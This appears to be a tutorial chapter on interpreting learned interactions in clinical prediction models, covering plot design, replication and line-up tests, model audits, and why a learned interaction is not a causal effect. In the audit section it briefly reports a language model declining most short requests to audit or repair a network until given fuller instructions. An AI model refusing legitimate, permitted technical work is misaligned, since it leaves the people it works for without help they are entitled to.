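Some differences between curves cannot come from the probability scale alone. Padmanabhan and colleagues plotted heart patients' predicted probabilities against ST depression, another electrocardiogram measurement. Some patients' curves were U-shaped, while others only rose or only fell. The sigmoid never changes the order of two predictions, so if the model's log-odds were additive, all the curves would rise and fall over the same ranges. The different shapes therefore show that this random forest had learned interactions, although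 those interactions could still be noise.

A drawback of a log-odds axis is that a rise in risk from 0.1% to 0.2% looks as large as one from 23% to 38%. One solution is to draw the plot in log-odds and label the axis with the matching probabilities. The analyst should also average the log-odds of the background patients, because averaging their probabilities first can create an interaction even on a log-odds axis.

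### Colour and bins

*vivid* (2022), a paper on the package by Inglis and colleagues, describes how plotting software often sets the colour scale automatically from the smallest and largest values. The strongest pair in a matrix then gets the darkest colour even if its interaction is trivial. To compare two models, the analyst needs to set the same limits for both. If the limits are too narrow, the package gives every value beyond them the colour of the nearest limit.

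For a residual table, the neutral colour should be at zero, with equal limits on both sides. The earlier table that allowed for correlated features had residuals of 0.04, −0.36, −0.12 and 0.18. An automatic scale would put the neutral colour halfway between the extremes, at −0.09. The cell for patients with neither factor, whose residual is only 0.04, would then look about half as red as the reddest cell, and the −0.12 cell would look almost neutral.

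Wide bins can hide where an interaction occurs. Suppose 80% of the patients with raised creatinine have a mild increase, with an interaction of 0.2, and the other 20% have a severe increase, with an interaction of 2.7. A single bin for raised creatinine would show the average, 0.7, which describes neither group. Narrower bins would separate the groups, but each bin would contain fewer patients. Of the about 50 patients over 75 with raised creatinine in the earlier example, only about ten would have a severe increase.

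### Marking regions with few patients

A heatmap colours every cell, including those without patients. Nahar and colleagues use small marks along the axes to show how common each value is. But the marks describe one feature at a time, so they can't show that a combination is missing. For example, old age and pregnancy are both common in a hospital, but they don't occur together.

Inglis and colleagues instead blank out everything outside the convex hull, the area that a rubber band stretched around all the data points would enclose. This removes empty corners but not every empty region. In a simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, the data filled three quarters of a square and left one quarter empty. The hull would still enclose half of the empty quarter, where their random forest predicted a steep rise without any data. A safer choice is to print the number of patients in each cell and to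 hatch or blank out cells below a minimum.

On ICE plots, a dot can mark each patient's actual value. Goldstein and colleagues did this for a small neural network that predicted wine ratings. For many wines with little alcohol, the predicted rating fell with rising pH and then rose again. The rising part had no dots, so the network was extrapolating there.

### Showing variation between retrained models

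A plot of one network can't show whether another network would learn the same pattern. *vivid* reports that a random forest and a boosted-tree model had different strongest interactions on a set of house prices. The spread of curves in an ICE plot doesn't show this uncertainty either, because it reflects how one model's predictions differ between patients.

The simplest solution is to draw the same plot for several retrained networks. If a second network had an interaction of 0.5 between age and creatinine, the team could draw both networks' lines on the same axes, or their residual tables side by side with the same colour limits. In a table of averages, each cell should also show the range across networks.

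Goldstein and colleagues propose a visual test, the line-up, for whether a pattern could arise without a real interaction:

1. Fit a model in which the chosen feature has no interactions, and calculate its errors.
2. Shuffle the errors or randomly flip their signs, and add them to that model's predictions. This gives new outcomes in which the feature has no interactions.
3. Retrain the original type of model on these outcomes and draw the same ICE plot.
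4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 19 such plots, and hide the real one among them.

A viewer would pick out the real plot by chance one time in 20. The real plot was easy to identify in the depression trial, but viewers could easily confuse the wine network's plot with one of the others. The evidence for an interaction in the wine network was therefore only modest, although the original plot had seemed to show one clearly. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the analyst could replace step 2 by drawing new outcomes at random from the additive model's predicted probabilities.

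## Reading the plots to see what a clinical model has learned

Shao and colleagues trained their dementia network partly to find out how race interacts with other risk factors. The 500,000 veterans were all Black or White, at least 65 years old and free of diagnosed dementia at the start. Within ten years, 88,027 were diagnosed with dementia. The other 411,973 survived the ten years without a diagnosis. The study excluded patients who died within ten years, which removed many of the oldest. The network's AUC was 0.740, and at the researchers' chosen threshold it missed about 40% of the dementia cases.

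### Age, weight and race in the dementia network

The table shows some of the network's scores. The middle column is the average change in log-odds per unit of the feature, and the last column is the interaction score between that feature and being Black.

| Feature | Average effect | Interaction with being Black |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 2.198 | 0.689 |
| Body-mass index (BMI) | −0.738 | −0.533 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.248 | 0.185 |
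| Chronic kidney disease | 0.693 | 0.147 |
| Stroke | 0.974 | 0.137 |
| Traumatic brain injury | 1.342 | 0.090 |
| Depression | 1.160 | −0.049 |

The network predicts a higher risk for older veterans, and the interaction score of 0.689 means that the risk rises more steeply with age among Black veterans. The score corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2 over the whole age range, not one year, because Shao and colleagues rescaled age to run from 0 to 1. If that range were 65 to 100, a ten-year difference in age would give an interaction of 0.20, or an odds ratio of about 1.2.

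About 9% of the veterans were Black. If the two groups were otherwise similar, these scores imply that the log-odds rise from the youngest to the oldest veterans by about 2.1 for White veterans and about 2.8 for Black veterans. On a plot with age on the horizontal axis, both groups' lines would rise and the gap between them would widen by 0.69. The study gives only average scores for these interactions, so we can't tell whether the gap widens steadily or mainly at certain ages.

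A higher BMI, by contrast, lowers the predicted risk, by about 0.7 across the whole range for White veterans and 1.2 for Black veterans. The gap between the two groups again builds up over the whole range. If BMI ran from 15 to 60, a five-point difference would give an interaction of only −0.06.

The ranking also depends on the units. Age and BMI are the network's only continuous features, so only their scores compare the two ends of a range. For a ten-year difference in age, the interaction between age and race is about as large as the one between atrial fibrillation and race.

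None of the scores has an uncertainty interval. White was the reference value for race, so each score averages over Black veterans only, and some of these averages cover very few people. Only 345 veterans in the dataset had a traumatic brain injury. If such injuries were equally common among Black and White veterans, the score of 0.090 comes from about 30 people. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that a different sample of patients or a different training run could change the scores.

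Interaction estimates depend on the method, even for the same network. The researchers also fitted a surrogate model with product terms to the network's predictions, which gave 0.41 for age and race and −0.68 for BMI and race. Both methods give the same direction for each interaction, but they differ on which interaction is stronger. One likely reason is that the surrogate fits a single coefficient to everyone, which can differ from an average over Black veterans if the interaction is not a simple product. It would be reasonable to report that the network's predicted risk rises more steeply with age for Black veterans, but not that the interaction is 0.69 rather than 0.41.

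### Why agreement with published findings is weak validation

Shao and colleagues found published results that pointed in the same direction as their scores for age and BMI, and they regard this as support for their method. This is weak evidence because there are only two possible directions, so if both scores were pure noise, both would still match a quarter of the time. The researchers published 24 scores involving race and compared only these two with earlier studies.

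The earlier studies don't test the interactions very directly either. For age, the comparison is with *Differences in Rates of Dementia Between Ethno-Racial Groups* (1997), in which Guland, Wilder and colleagues interviewed 1,449 people aged 65 or over living at home in north Manhattan and added 40 nursing home residents. Dementia was more common among African Americans than among non-Hispanic White people in all three age groups, but they did not test whether the difference changed with age. A gap in percentages can widen with age even if the log-odds are additive.

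The dementia network also has no feature for education, so its race feature could be acting partly as a proxy for it. When Guland and colleagues controlled for age and education in a regression, race and ethnicity were no longer significantly associated with dementia, although a difference remained when they adjusted the groups to the same age and education profile.

For BMI, the comparison is with *Racial and ethnic differences in trends in dementia prevalence and risk factors*, in which Chen and Zissimopoulos (2018) fitted separate regressions for White, Black and Hispanic people. Separate regressions nearly always give somewhat different coefficients, so a difference between them is not evidence of an interaction unless someone tests it.

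A much larger study of veterans gives less support for the age interaction. Kornblith, Bahorik and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Race and Ethnicity With Incidence of Dementia Among Older Adults*, followed 1,869,090 veterans aged 55 or over and did not exclude those who died. After adjustment for other factors, the rate of new dementia diagnoses at any given age was 1.54 times as high among Black veterans as among White veterans. Their check of the model found no sign that this ratio changed with age.

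This doesn't flatly contradict the network, because the odds ratio can change with age even when the rate ratio is constant. Suppose the ten-year risk for White veterans rises from 10% at the youngest ages to 50% at the oldest. A rate ratio of 1.54 then gives an odds ratio of 1.59 at the youngest ages and 1.91 at the oldest, which is an interaction of about 0.19 in log-odds. This interaction has the same sign as the network's 0.69 but is about a quarter as large.

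Another study may suggest the opposite. In *Lifetime risk of incident dementia and incident mild cognitive impairment*, 10% of dementia cases among Black participants occurred before age 75, compared with 3% among White participants. This could mean the relative difference is largest at younger ages. But the Black participants also joined the study and died at younger ages, which could explain part of this gap. An analyst looking for agreement could therefore find a study to support either direction.

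Agreement with a published study is least helpful when the study and the network share an error. If a hospital fails to record some deaths, a regression and a neural network trained on its records will both learn that those patients survive. A published study that used the same records would then seem to confirm what the network learned.

### Finding a group whose deaths went unrecorded

In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether an auditor could find this kind of error. They simulated patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, and trained networks to predict death within a month. Because they wrote the simulation, they knew what each network should have learned.

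They began with a simpler test. To ten clinical features, such as age and hypertension, they added ten invented laboratory values between 0 and 10, so that medical knowledge could not help anyone guess the answer. In some cohorts of 20,000 patients, they planted an interaction between two of these values by adding this term to the log-odds:

1.6 × s(l₅) × s(l₈), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2(x − 5)))

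The function s is close to 0 for values below 3 and close to 1 for values above 7, so the risk rises only when both laboratory values are high. The second difference between values of 2 and 8 is 1.58. In other cohorts, either one laboratory value raised the risk once it passed a threshold, or there was no planted relationship.

Liu and Yang then asked OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra to explain each network and write a simple formula that reproduced its predictions. With a tool for running calculations on the network, GPT-6 Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, 21 of which involved an interaction. The relationship's strength in the formula was between 0.85 and 1.11 times its strength in the network. In 21 runs on networks with nothing planted, GPT-6 Astra never reported one of these relationships.

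The results were equally good whether the tool contained the network's weights or returned only predictions, so a hospital could audit a vendor's network this way without asking for the weights. Without the tool, GPT-6 Astra did well on networks with 353 weights but found the interaction in only one of three runs on a network with 3,457. In the failed runs, it calculated the slopes at one central point and extended them in straight lines, which cannot represent an interaction.

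For the main audit, Liu and Yang lowered the recorded log-odds of death by 3.0 for women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of patients. This imitates what happens when families take dying patients home and the hospital never records the deaths. A network trained on these records predicted log-odds of death 1.60 lower for these women than a network trained on correct records. A woman whose predicted risk should have been 30% would get about 8%.

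This error involves three features: sex, occupation and age. A pairwise plot would understate it. If the drop were exactly 1.6 in this group and zero elsewhere, and ages were spread evenly from 18 to 90, the average second difference for sex and farming would be −0.56. Separate plots by age would show −1.6 for patients above 65 and zero for those below.

GPT-6 Astra searched for whole groups instead of pairs. It created an artificial population in which each yes-or-no feature was present half the time, and fitted an additive model to the network's predictions for that population. It then looked for groups where the network's predictions differed from the additive model's. Balancing the population roughly doubles the share of women farmers over 65, which makes the error easier to see. With the calculation tool, GPT-6 Astra found the group in all six runs and identified almost exactly the right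 patients. In six runs on the network trained on correct records, it raised one false alarm, about patients with a very low laboratory value.

The task was hard to define. Given a one-sentence instruction and no tool, GPT-6 Astra declined 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair a network, mainly because the request did not specify what to compare a group's risk with. A longer instruction to choose a sensible comparison and name it ended the refusals. Human readers also have to choose a comparison, because a prediction can only be too low relative to something, and a report should state which comparison was used.

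An ordinary script did about as well as the weaker language models. It searched combinations of up to three yes-or-no conditions with an optional age limit, and took less than a second. Like two of those models, it found women farmers but put the age limit at 70 instead of 65. A third model missed the group, as did a second script that used a regression tree. Liu and Yang point out that they designed the first script knowing what kind of group to look for, and that a hospital would not know this.

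Finding the group was easier than correcting the network. When asked to raise the women's log-odds by exactly 1.6 and leave other patients' unchanged, GPT-6 Astra with the tool raised them by 1.48 to 1.49 but changed other patients' log-odds by an average of about 0.2. A script raised the women's by 1.51 and changed the others by 0.13.

An audit like this also can't show why the predictions are low. Comparing predicted deaths with recorded deaths, the usual check, would make the biased network look accurate because the records contain the same error. The hospital would have to find out what happened to the women who went home.

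### Artefacts that several networks share

In the audits, GPT-6 Astra also reported patterns that Liu and Yang had not planted, including three to eight unexpected relationships per run in networks with nothing planted. It described these networks correctly, because their predictions did change by about 0.3 to 0.5 in log-odds across the range of a laboratory value. But the simulated patients' risk did not depend on those values.

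Some artefacts were larger and more consistent. When the data contained a threshold effect of one laboratory value, l₃, the networks also learned negative interactions between l₃ and other laboratory values. Three networks trained on resampled versions of one cohort gave −0.55, −0.57 and −0.85 for the interaction between l₃ and l₁₀, whose true value was zero. These artefacts are roughly a third to half the size of the planted interaction of 1.58.

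These networks had the same design and training method. They also shared many patients, because resampling draws from the same cohort with replacement. A replication test would remove only the overlap in patients.

The simulated networks were small and the planted patterns simple, so the success rates may be lower for real hospital models. The artefacts appeared even in these easy conditions, so they are a concern for other models too.

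### Smoking and obesity in the insurance model

The words "changes sign" can mislead a reader about what a model has learned. In Oh's insurance example, a random forest that predicts medical charges from 1,338 records, the interaction part of smoking's effect changes sign at a BMI of 30. This may sound as if smoking reduces charges for thinner people, but adding the effect of smoking alone shows that it does not:

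| Smokers | Effect of smoking alone | Interaction part | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMI of 30 or more | about +$18,800 | +$7,200 | about +$26,000 |
| BMI below 30 | about +$18,800 | −$8,800 | about +$10,000 |

Smoking raises the predicted charges for both obese and thinner patients. The effect of smoking alone is an average over background patients with all levels of BMI, so it is too low for obese smokers and too high for thinner ones. The interaction part corrects for this by being positive for obese smokers and negative for thinner ones. A reader who saw only a plot of the interaction part would wrongly conclude that smoking lowers the predicted charges for thinner patients, so it is best to show the total effect next to it.

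The average interaction of $7,200 is large, but it comes from only seven of the 50 people whose predictions Oh explained. Smoking and BMI were still by far the strongest pair in the model, at an average of $3,464, followed by age and number of children at $899.

As a check, Oh switched each person's smoking status, left everything else unchanged, and compared the change in the prediction with the total effect. The correlation was 0.963. This shows that the calculation works, but it is hardly an independent test, because the two numbers are calculated in almost the same way for a yes-or-no feature. For example, if 20% of the background patients smoke, a smoker's total effect is 80% of the change from switching.

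A more demanding check is to change BMI instead. If the model has learned a boundary at 30, raising a smoker's BMI from 29 to 31 should increase the predicted charges by thousands of dollars, while the same change for a non-smoker should make little difference.

Oh also notes that analysts commonly include an interaction between obesity and smoking when they model this dataset, and cites a textbook that does so. But both analyses use the same records, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. The textbook, Lantz (2013), *Machine Learning with R*, describes the dataset as simulated, although Oh lists it among the real ones. A sudden change at a BMI of exactly 30, the usual cut-off for obesity, may therefore come from a rule in the simulation. A doctor would have good reason to be suspicious of it, since health doesn't normally change abruptly at a round number. Oh describes the pattern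 as a property of the model, not as a causal claim about medical costs.

### A procedure for reading an interaction

These cases suggest four steps for a clinical team. The age and creatinine example, with its interaction of 0.7, shows how each would work.

1. **Compare the plot with clinical expectation.** The team should write down the expected direction and rough size before looking at the plot, because doctors can explain almost any result afterwards. A positive interaction could mean that older patients have less reserve to cope with kidney failure. A negative one could mean that they have so many other risks that raised creatinine adds little. A surprising result is a reason to investigate, not proof of an error, and an expected result still needs the other steps.

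2. **Look for subgroups.** The team should redraw the plot separately for groups such as women and men, or patients from different wards. If the 0.7 comes almost entirely from one ward, the cause may be how that ward measures creatinine or records deaths. Groups that often have incomplete follow-up deserve particular attention.

3. **Check the size.** An interaction of 0.7 raises the predicted risk of an older patient with raised creatinine from 23% to 38%, which could change a clinical decision. For a continuous feature, the team should first convert the interaction to a realistic difference, such as ten years of age. It should also find out how large an interaction its network learns when there is none. One way is to retrain the network on outcomes drawn from an additive model, as in the line-up test. Because the additive model keeps the strong curved effects, this can reveal artefacts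 like those involving l₃. If the retrained networks often show interactions of 0.5, then 0.7 is not very convincing.

4. **Test the suspicion with new queries to the model.** The team should state what it expects and then change the inputs to check. Changing raised creatinine to normal should lower the log-odds by about 1.5 for patients over 75 and by 0.8 for younger ones. If someone suspects that frailty is responsible, the team can repeat this for frail and non-frail patients. The changed patients should still resemble real ones, or the answers may be meaningless.

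The fourth step can find errors that ordinary test data miss. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) studied small networks that decide whether a radiotherapy request can go to automated planning or needs a physicist. For some networks, every training request that broke a rule about the dose to the jaw also broke a rule about the maximum dose. A network could then ignore the jaw rule and still get all of those requests right. Test cases from the same source would not reveal the error, but a new request that breaks only the jaw rule does.

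Nusrat and Nusrat gave Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, the networks' weights but no tools. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks but correctly cleared only two of five healthy ones, so they checked each of its claims against about 420,000 requests. Under their stricter rule, a claim counted only if at least 100 requests matched its description and the network made the stated error in at least 80% of them. A clinical team could set a similar standard before it runs queries to test a suspicion from a doctor, a plot or a language model.

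## Why a learned interaction is not yet a causal medical relationship

Suppose the 0.7 interaction between age and creatinine has passed every check so far. A second network learned it too, it appears in every large subgroup, and the network responds as expected when the team changes its inputs. These checks only test how the network behaves, so they don't show that poor kidney function is more dangerous for older patients.

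### Three different claims

"Age and creatinine interact" can mean any of the following:

- **The model claim:** the network uses the two features jointly, and the second difference of its predictions is 0.7.
- **The association claim:** among real patients, raised creatinine goes with a larger increase in the log-odds of recorded death at older ages.
- **The causal claim:** if someone changed a patient's kidney function, the risk of death would change more in an older patient than in a younger one.

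Second differences are enough to establish the model claim. To establish the association claim, the team has to compare recorded deaths in the four groups of patients. The causal claim requires further evidence, because patients with raised creatinine also differ from other patients in their illnesses and treatment. Epidemiologists have long used the term "effect modification" loosely, and *A counterfactual approach to bias and effect modification* recommends that researchers distinguish a difference in associations from a difference in effects.

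### Effect modification and causal interaction

*On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification* (VanderWeele, 2009) separates two versions of the causal claim by the number of interventions each involves. Y₁ is the outcome a person would have with a treatment, and Y₀ is the outcome without it. When Y has two subscripts, the second refers to an intervention on another variable, Q.

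- **Effect modification** involves one intervention. The treatment's effect differs between people who already have different values of Q: the mean of Y₁ − Y₀ among people with Q = 1 is not the same as among people with Q = 0.
- **Causal interaction** involves two interventions. The treatment's effect depends on the value to which we set Q: across the whole population, the mean of Y₁₁ − Y₀₁ is not the same as the mean of Y₁₀ − Y₀₀.

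*Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives an example of effect modification. We can ask whether attending religious services affects people born in Australia differently from people born in Egypt, without imagining that anyone could change where they were born.

Effect modification can occur without causal interaction. In VanderWeele's example, a gene alters how well a blood pressure drug works and is also associated with hair colour. The drug's effect therefore differs by hair colour, but dyeing someone's hair would not change how well the drug works for them.

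Comparing groups can also miss a real causal interaction. VanderWeele imagines a weight-loss drug that lowers a child's weight by 12 units if every child exercises and by 7 if none does. Sugar weakens the drug, and the children who exercise most also eat the most sugar. As a result, the drug lowers weight by 10 units both among the children who actually exercise and among those who don't, so a comparison of the two groups would show no interaction. VanderWeele says exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but partial cancellation is entirely possible.

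The two versions agree when the data include everything that confounds either variable's effect on the outcome, and Q comes before the treatment. Otherwise they need different evidence. *The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology*, a 2026 review, found 107 studies that examined race and ethnicity as effect modifiers, 23 of which described their approach only with terms such as "interaction" or "stratification". The review explains that studies of effect modification should not adjust for confounding between the modifier and the outcome. A team can therefore study whether a treatment works equally well for Black and White patients without removing the influence of income differences between the groups, but it would have to remove that influence before claiming a causal interaction.

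Effect modification has a direction, but a network's second difference treats the two features alike, so it can't show which one modifies the effect of the other. Because nobody can change a patient's age, the useful question for doctors is usually whether age modifies the effect of a kidney treatment.

### How treatment can make the riskiest patients look safe

Suppose that without treatment, age and creatinine simply add up, so there is no interaction. Doctors know that patients with both factors are at high risk, so they treat all of them and nobody else. The treatment lowers the log-odds of death by 1.5:

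| Patients | Log-odds without treatment | Log-odds in the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | −3.0 (0.047) | −3.0 (0.047) |
| Raised creatinine only | −2.2 (0.100) | −2.2 (0.100) |
| Age over 75 only | −2.0 (0.119) | −2.0 (0.119) |
| Both factors | −1.2 (0.231) | −2.7 (0.063) |

A network trained on these records learns the last column, which has an interaction of −2.7 + 2.0 + 2.2 − 3.0 = −1.5. Patients with both factors seem safer than patients with only one. If the hospital used the network to decide whom to treat, it would stop treating patients with both factors, and their risk of death would rise from 6% to 23%.

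The replication test would not catch this, because any network trained on other patients from the same hospital would learn the same pattern.

Adding treatment as a feature doesn't help either, because the data contain no untreated patients with both factors. If doctors treated a random half of these patients, a network without the treatment feature would learn an interaction of −0.56. With the feature, it could learn the untreated risk correctly. In practice, doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so the treated and untreated groups would differ in other ways too.

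### The pneumonia study

The best-known real case began in the mid-1990s, when a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. Caruana and colleagues report that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On another dataset, their AUC was higher by about 0.02.

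A less accurate system, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk below that of other patients. But a model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit might have sent asthma patients home.

The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, but they couldn't find out what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women may also have received more intensive care and looked safe for the same reason. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by changing one coefficient.

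Nobody had seen the asthma pattern in the neural networks. Because the rule-based system learned it, Caruana and colleagues infer that the networks must have learned it too. Some later writers, including Padmanabhan and colleagues, say that a black-box model learned it. The inference is very plausible, since several other kinds of model found the same pattern.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GA²M, the additive model with pair surfaces, to one of the same datasets. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and 46 features. The model used ten of the 1,035 possible pairs and had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846). Its curves showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the earlier project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect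 that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care.

The asthma finding is a main effect rather than a pairwise interaction. It arose because intensive care changes the risk of asthma patients and the data had no feature for intensive care, so the model couldn't represent this change. If only older asthma patients had gone to intensive care, the model would probably have learned an interaction between age and asthma instead. The evidence for this explanation is limited because the 2015 study relies on what doctors knew about admissions and doesn't compare asthma patients inside and outside intensive care.

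### What the pneumonia pair plots can tell us

The study includes heatmaps of five pairs: age with cancer, age with respiration rate, respiration rate with blood urea nitrogen, blood urea nitrogen with glucose, and blood urea nitrogen with sodium. Caruana and colleagues discuss only age and cancer. They report that risk rises with age in patients without cancer, but that among patients with cancer, the youngest have the highest risk. They think this probably reflects the difference between childhood and adult cancers.

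This is a reasonable guess, but the data record cancer only as yes or no, so they can't be used to test it. If the guess is right, age is a proxy for the type of cancer, much like hair colour in VanderWeele's example.

The pattern may also be weaker than it looks. The heatmap values run from about −0.2 to 0.5, a range of 0.7. The separate age curve rises by about 0.6 between patients under 50 and those over 85. Even if the youngest cancer patients had the highest heatmap value and the oldest had the lowest, the total risk score would fall by only about 0.1 with age.

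Blood urea nitrogen appears in three of the five heatmaps, and it is recorded as zero when nobody measured it or staff assumed it was normal. The model predicts a lower risk for these patients, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. Part of an interaction between blood urea nitrogen and another feature could therefore reflect doctors' decisions about testing rather than the patients' kidney function. Heart rate has the same problem, since 91% of patients have a recorded rate of zero and none has a rate between 40 and 120.

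Caruana and colleagues propose repairing the model by deleting the asthma term or having experts redraw it. A redrawn term would come from medical judgement, because the data don't show how asthma patients would do without intensive care. The repaired model would probably predict deaths in the original records less accurately, because those records include the benefit of treatment.

*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* reanalysed the pneumonia data in 2025 and found that the odds of death were 20% lower for patients with asthma, 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease and over 30% lower for those with a history of chest pain. These results did not depend on the type of model, so a different algorithm would not solve the problem.

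The same study found a similar pattern for creatinine in more recent intensive care data. Risk was highest at moderately raised levels of 3–5 mg/dL and fell at higher levels. The use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and 6 mg/dL, which suggests that treatment lowered the risk of the patients with the worst results. Alternatively, some patients with very high creatinine may have had stable, long-standing kidney disease and been in intensive care for something less dangerous. Either way, the pattern does not show that very high creatinine protects patients.

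### Confounding, survival and errors in the records

Treatment is only one source of misleading interactions. In each example below, age over 75 adds 1.0 to the log-odds of death and poor kidney function adds 0.8, with no interaction between them.

**Confounding** occurs when another variable affects both a feature and the outcome. For example, heart failure can damage the kidneys and also cause death. Suppose heart failure adds 2.0 to the log-odds of death but is missing from the records. If it affects 10% of patients with neither factor, 20% of those with one and 60% of those with both, the network learns an interaction of 0.44 between the two factors. If heart failure were included as a feature, the network could learn that the interaction is zero.

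**Selection by survival** can create an interaction because some people die before they enter the data. Suppose half of each of the four groups is frail, the records don't show who is frail, and frailty adds 2.0 to the log-odds of death in hospital. If everyone reached hospital, the network would learn an interaction of only −0.06. If 80% of the frail people with both factors died at home instead, only one in six patients arriving with both factors would be frail, and the network would learn an interaction of −0.71. The dementia study's exclusion of veterans who died could have had a similar effect.

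Causal researchers call this collider bias. A collider is a variable with two or more causes. Here, the collider is reaching hospital alive, which depends on age, kidney function and frailty. Looking only at people who reached hospital alive creates a link between frailty and both age and kidney function, even though there was none in the whole population.

**Biased outcome labels** distort the learned interaction most when the errors are uneven across groups. The network learns an interaction of only −0.05 if the hospital fails to record half of the deaths in every group, but −0.83 if it fails to record half of the deaths only among patients with both factors. The under-recording of women farmers' deaths in the earlier audit was an uneven error.

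**Measurement error** can also depend on age. Muscles produce creatinine, so an older patient with little muscle can have a normal creatinine result despite poor kidney function. Suppose 20% of patients have poor kidney function, and the test detects all these cases in younger patients but only half in older ones. The network then learns an interaction of −0.11, because the older patients with normal results include some with poor kidney function. This distortion is much smaller than the others, but larger measurement errors would increase it.

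Proxies can also produce misleading interactions. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, a study of patients taking GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and weight loss, notes that its most influential features may be markers of severe disease or complex treatment, not causes of the response. An interaction between two such markers might show only that the sickest patients tend to have both.

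These distortions can add up or cancel out, so a real interaction could also disappear from the network. A plot that shows no interaction is therefore not evidence that two causes act independently.

### Changing an input is not the same as changing a patient

Most methods for measuring interactions change the network's inputs and observe its output. This is an experiment on the network, so its result is causal only for the network. If an analyst changes the creatinine input from raised to normal and the predicted log-odds of death fall by 1.5, the change in the input caused the change in the prediction. Lowering a patient's creatinine would not necessarily have the same effect on their risk of death.

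*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) illustrates the difference between a predictive and a causal relationship with students' grades. If studying raises grades, a teacher can build a model that uses grades to estimate how many hours each student studied. Entering a higher grade raises the estimate, but giving a student extra marks doesn't change how long the student studied.

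Many laboratory values are like the grades. *From Signals to Causes* (Das and Tan, 2026) describes a simple causal model in which risk factors lead to disease, and the disease affects both the measurements and the patient's outcome. The measurements do not affect the outcome. The paper presents this as a conceptual framework without experiments, but it fits creatinine well. For example, the antibiotic trimethoprim can raise creatinine levels without damaging the kidneys. A network would probably predict a higher risk for a patient who took it, even though the patient's kidneys were no worse.

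Sometimes it isn't clear what changing a feature would mean. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used data on 7,773 fertility treatment cycles to predict live births. The two most important features were the woman's age and a five-level score for embryo quality. But the score also records how many embryos doctors transferred. Level 3 means one high-quality embryo, and level 4 means two embryos, of which one was high quality. Moving from level 3 to level 4 therefore adds a lower-quality embryo without improving the first one. An interaction between age and this score could reflect the quality of the embryos, the number transferred, or how doctors choose that number for women of different ages.

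### When a partial dependence plot has a causal interpretation

Partial dependence plots can sometimes show causal effects. Zhao and Hastie point out that the formula for partial dependence is the same as a standard formula in causal inference, called back-door adjustment:

average outcome if we set S to s = Σ E[Y | S = s, C = c] × P(C = c)

S stands for the features in the plot, and C for all the others. The formula takes the expected outcome for each combination of the other features and averages these outcomes over the whole population. Partial dependence averages the model's predictions in the same way. Because the formula uses expected outcomes, the analyst has to average probabilities here, not log-odds.

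Zhao and Hastie list three requirements for a causal interpretation: an accurate model, enough knowledge of what causes what, and a suitable plot. The second is the hardest to meet. The other features must satisfy two conditions:

1. None of them is a consequence of the features in the plot.
2. Together, they block every back-door path, which is a route that links the plotted features to the outcome through a common cause.

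The plot of age and creatinine probably fails both conditions. Age affects blood pressure, frailty and many other features, so holding these fixed removes part of its effect. Heart failure or another common cause may also be missing from the data. A plot of two treatments that doctors chose on the day of admission is more likely to meet them, if all the other features date from before that decision and include everything that influenced it. The data must also contain similar patients who received each combination of treatments.

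A causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to each of its effects, helps a team check these conditions. For the treatment example, the diagram would have arrows from age and creatinine to treatment, and from all three to death. Drawing it would remind the team that the network omits treatment. But drawing an arrow doesn't prove that it is right, and an ordinary causal diagram doesn't show whether two causes interact. *Heat, humidity and health impacts* describes a newer type that shows the joint effect of two exposures separately.

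Drawing the diagram also requires the team to decide which effect it wants to estimate. Zhao and Hastie distinguish a variable's total effect from its controlled direct effect, which is its effect when the variables between it and the outcome stay fixed. In data on Boston house prices, homes further from the city's employment centres tend to cost more. But when the other characteristics are held fixed, a random forest predicts lower prices for homes further away.

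The same distinction applies to the −1.5 interaction in the treatment example. If there is no confounding, the interaction correctly describes the total effect of having both factors at this hospital, including the extra care these patients receive. With treatment fixed at "none", the interaction is zero. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs to know the untreated risk.

### Testing a candidate interaction

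A factorial trial is the most direct test of a causal interaction between two treatments. Researchers randomly assign patients to the first treatment, the second, both or neither. Because assignment is random, the second difference of the four groups' outcomes estimates the causal interaction.

Such trials need many patients. With four groups of equal size, the standard error of the second difference is twice that of either treatment's average effect. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect therefore takes about four times as many patients as detecting the average effect itself, and about 16 times as many if the interaction is half as large.

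A trial cannot randomly assign age, but it can test whether age modifies a treatment's effect. Researchers could randomly assign a kidney treatment to patients with raised creatinine and compare its benefit in older and younger patients. Suppose the treatment removed all the extra risk associated with raised creatinine. If the network's 0.7 interaction were causal, the death rate would fall by 26 percentage points in older patients and 5 in younger ones. If the true log-odds were additive, the rate would still fall by 11 points in older patients, so a larger benefit at older ages would not be enough to confirm the interaction.

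VanderWeele explains that if researchers record subgroups before treatment, comparing them in a randomised trial can show effect modification, but usually not causal interaction. In the depression trial that Goldstein and colleagues analysed, for example, the model predicted that married patients would do better with cognitive therapy. If a larger randomised trial confirmed this, the finding would help doctors choose a treatment, but it would not show that getting married makes cognitive therapy work better.

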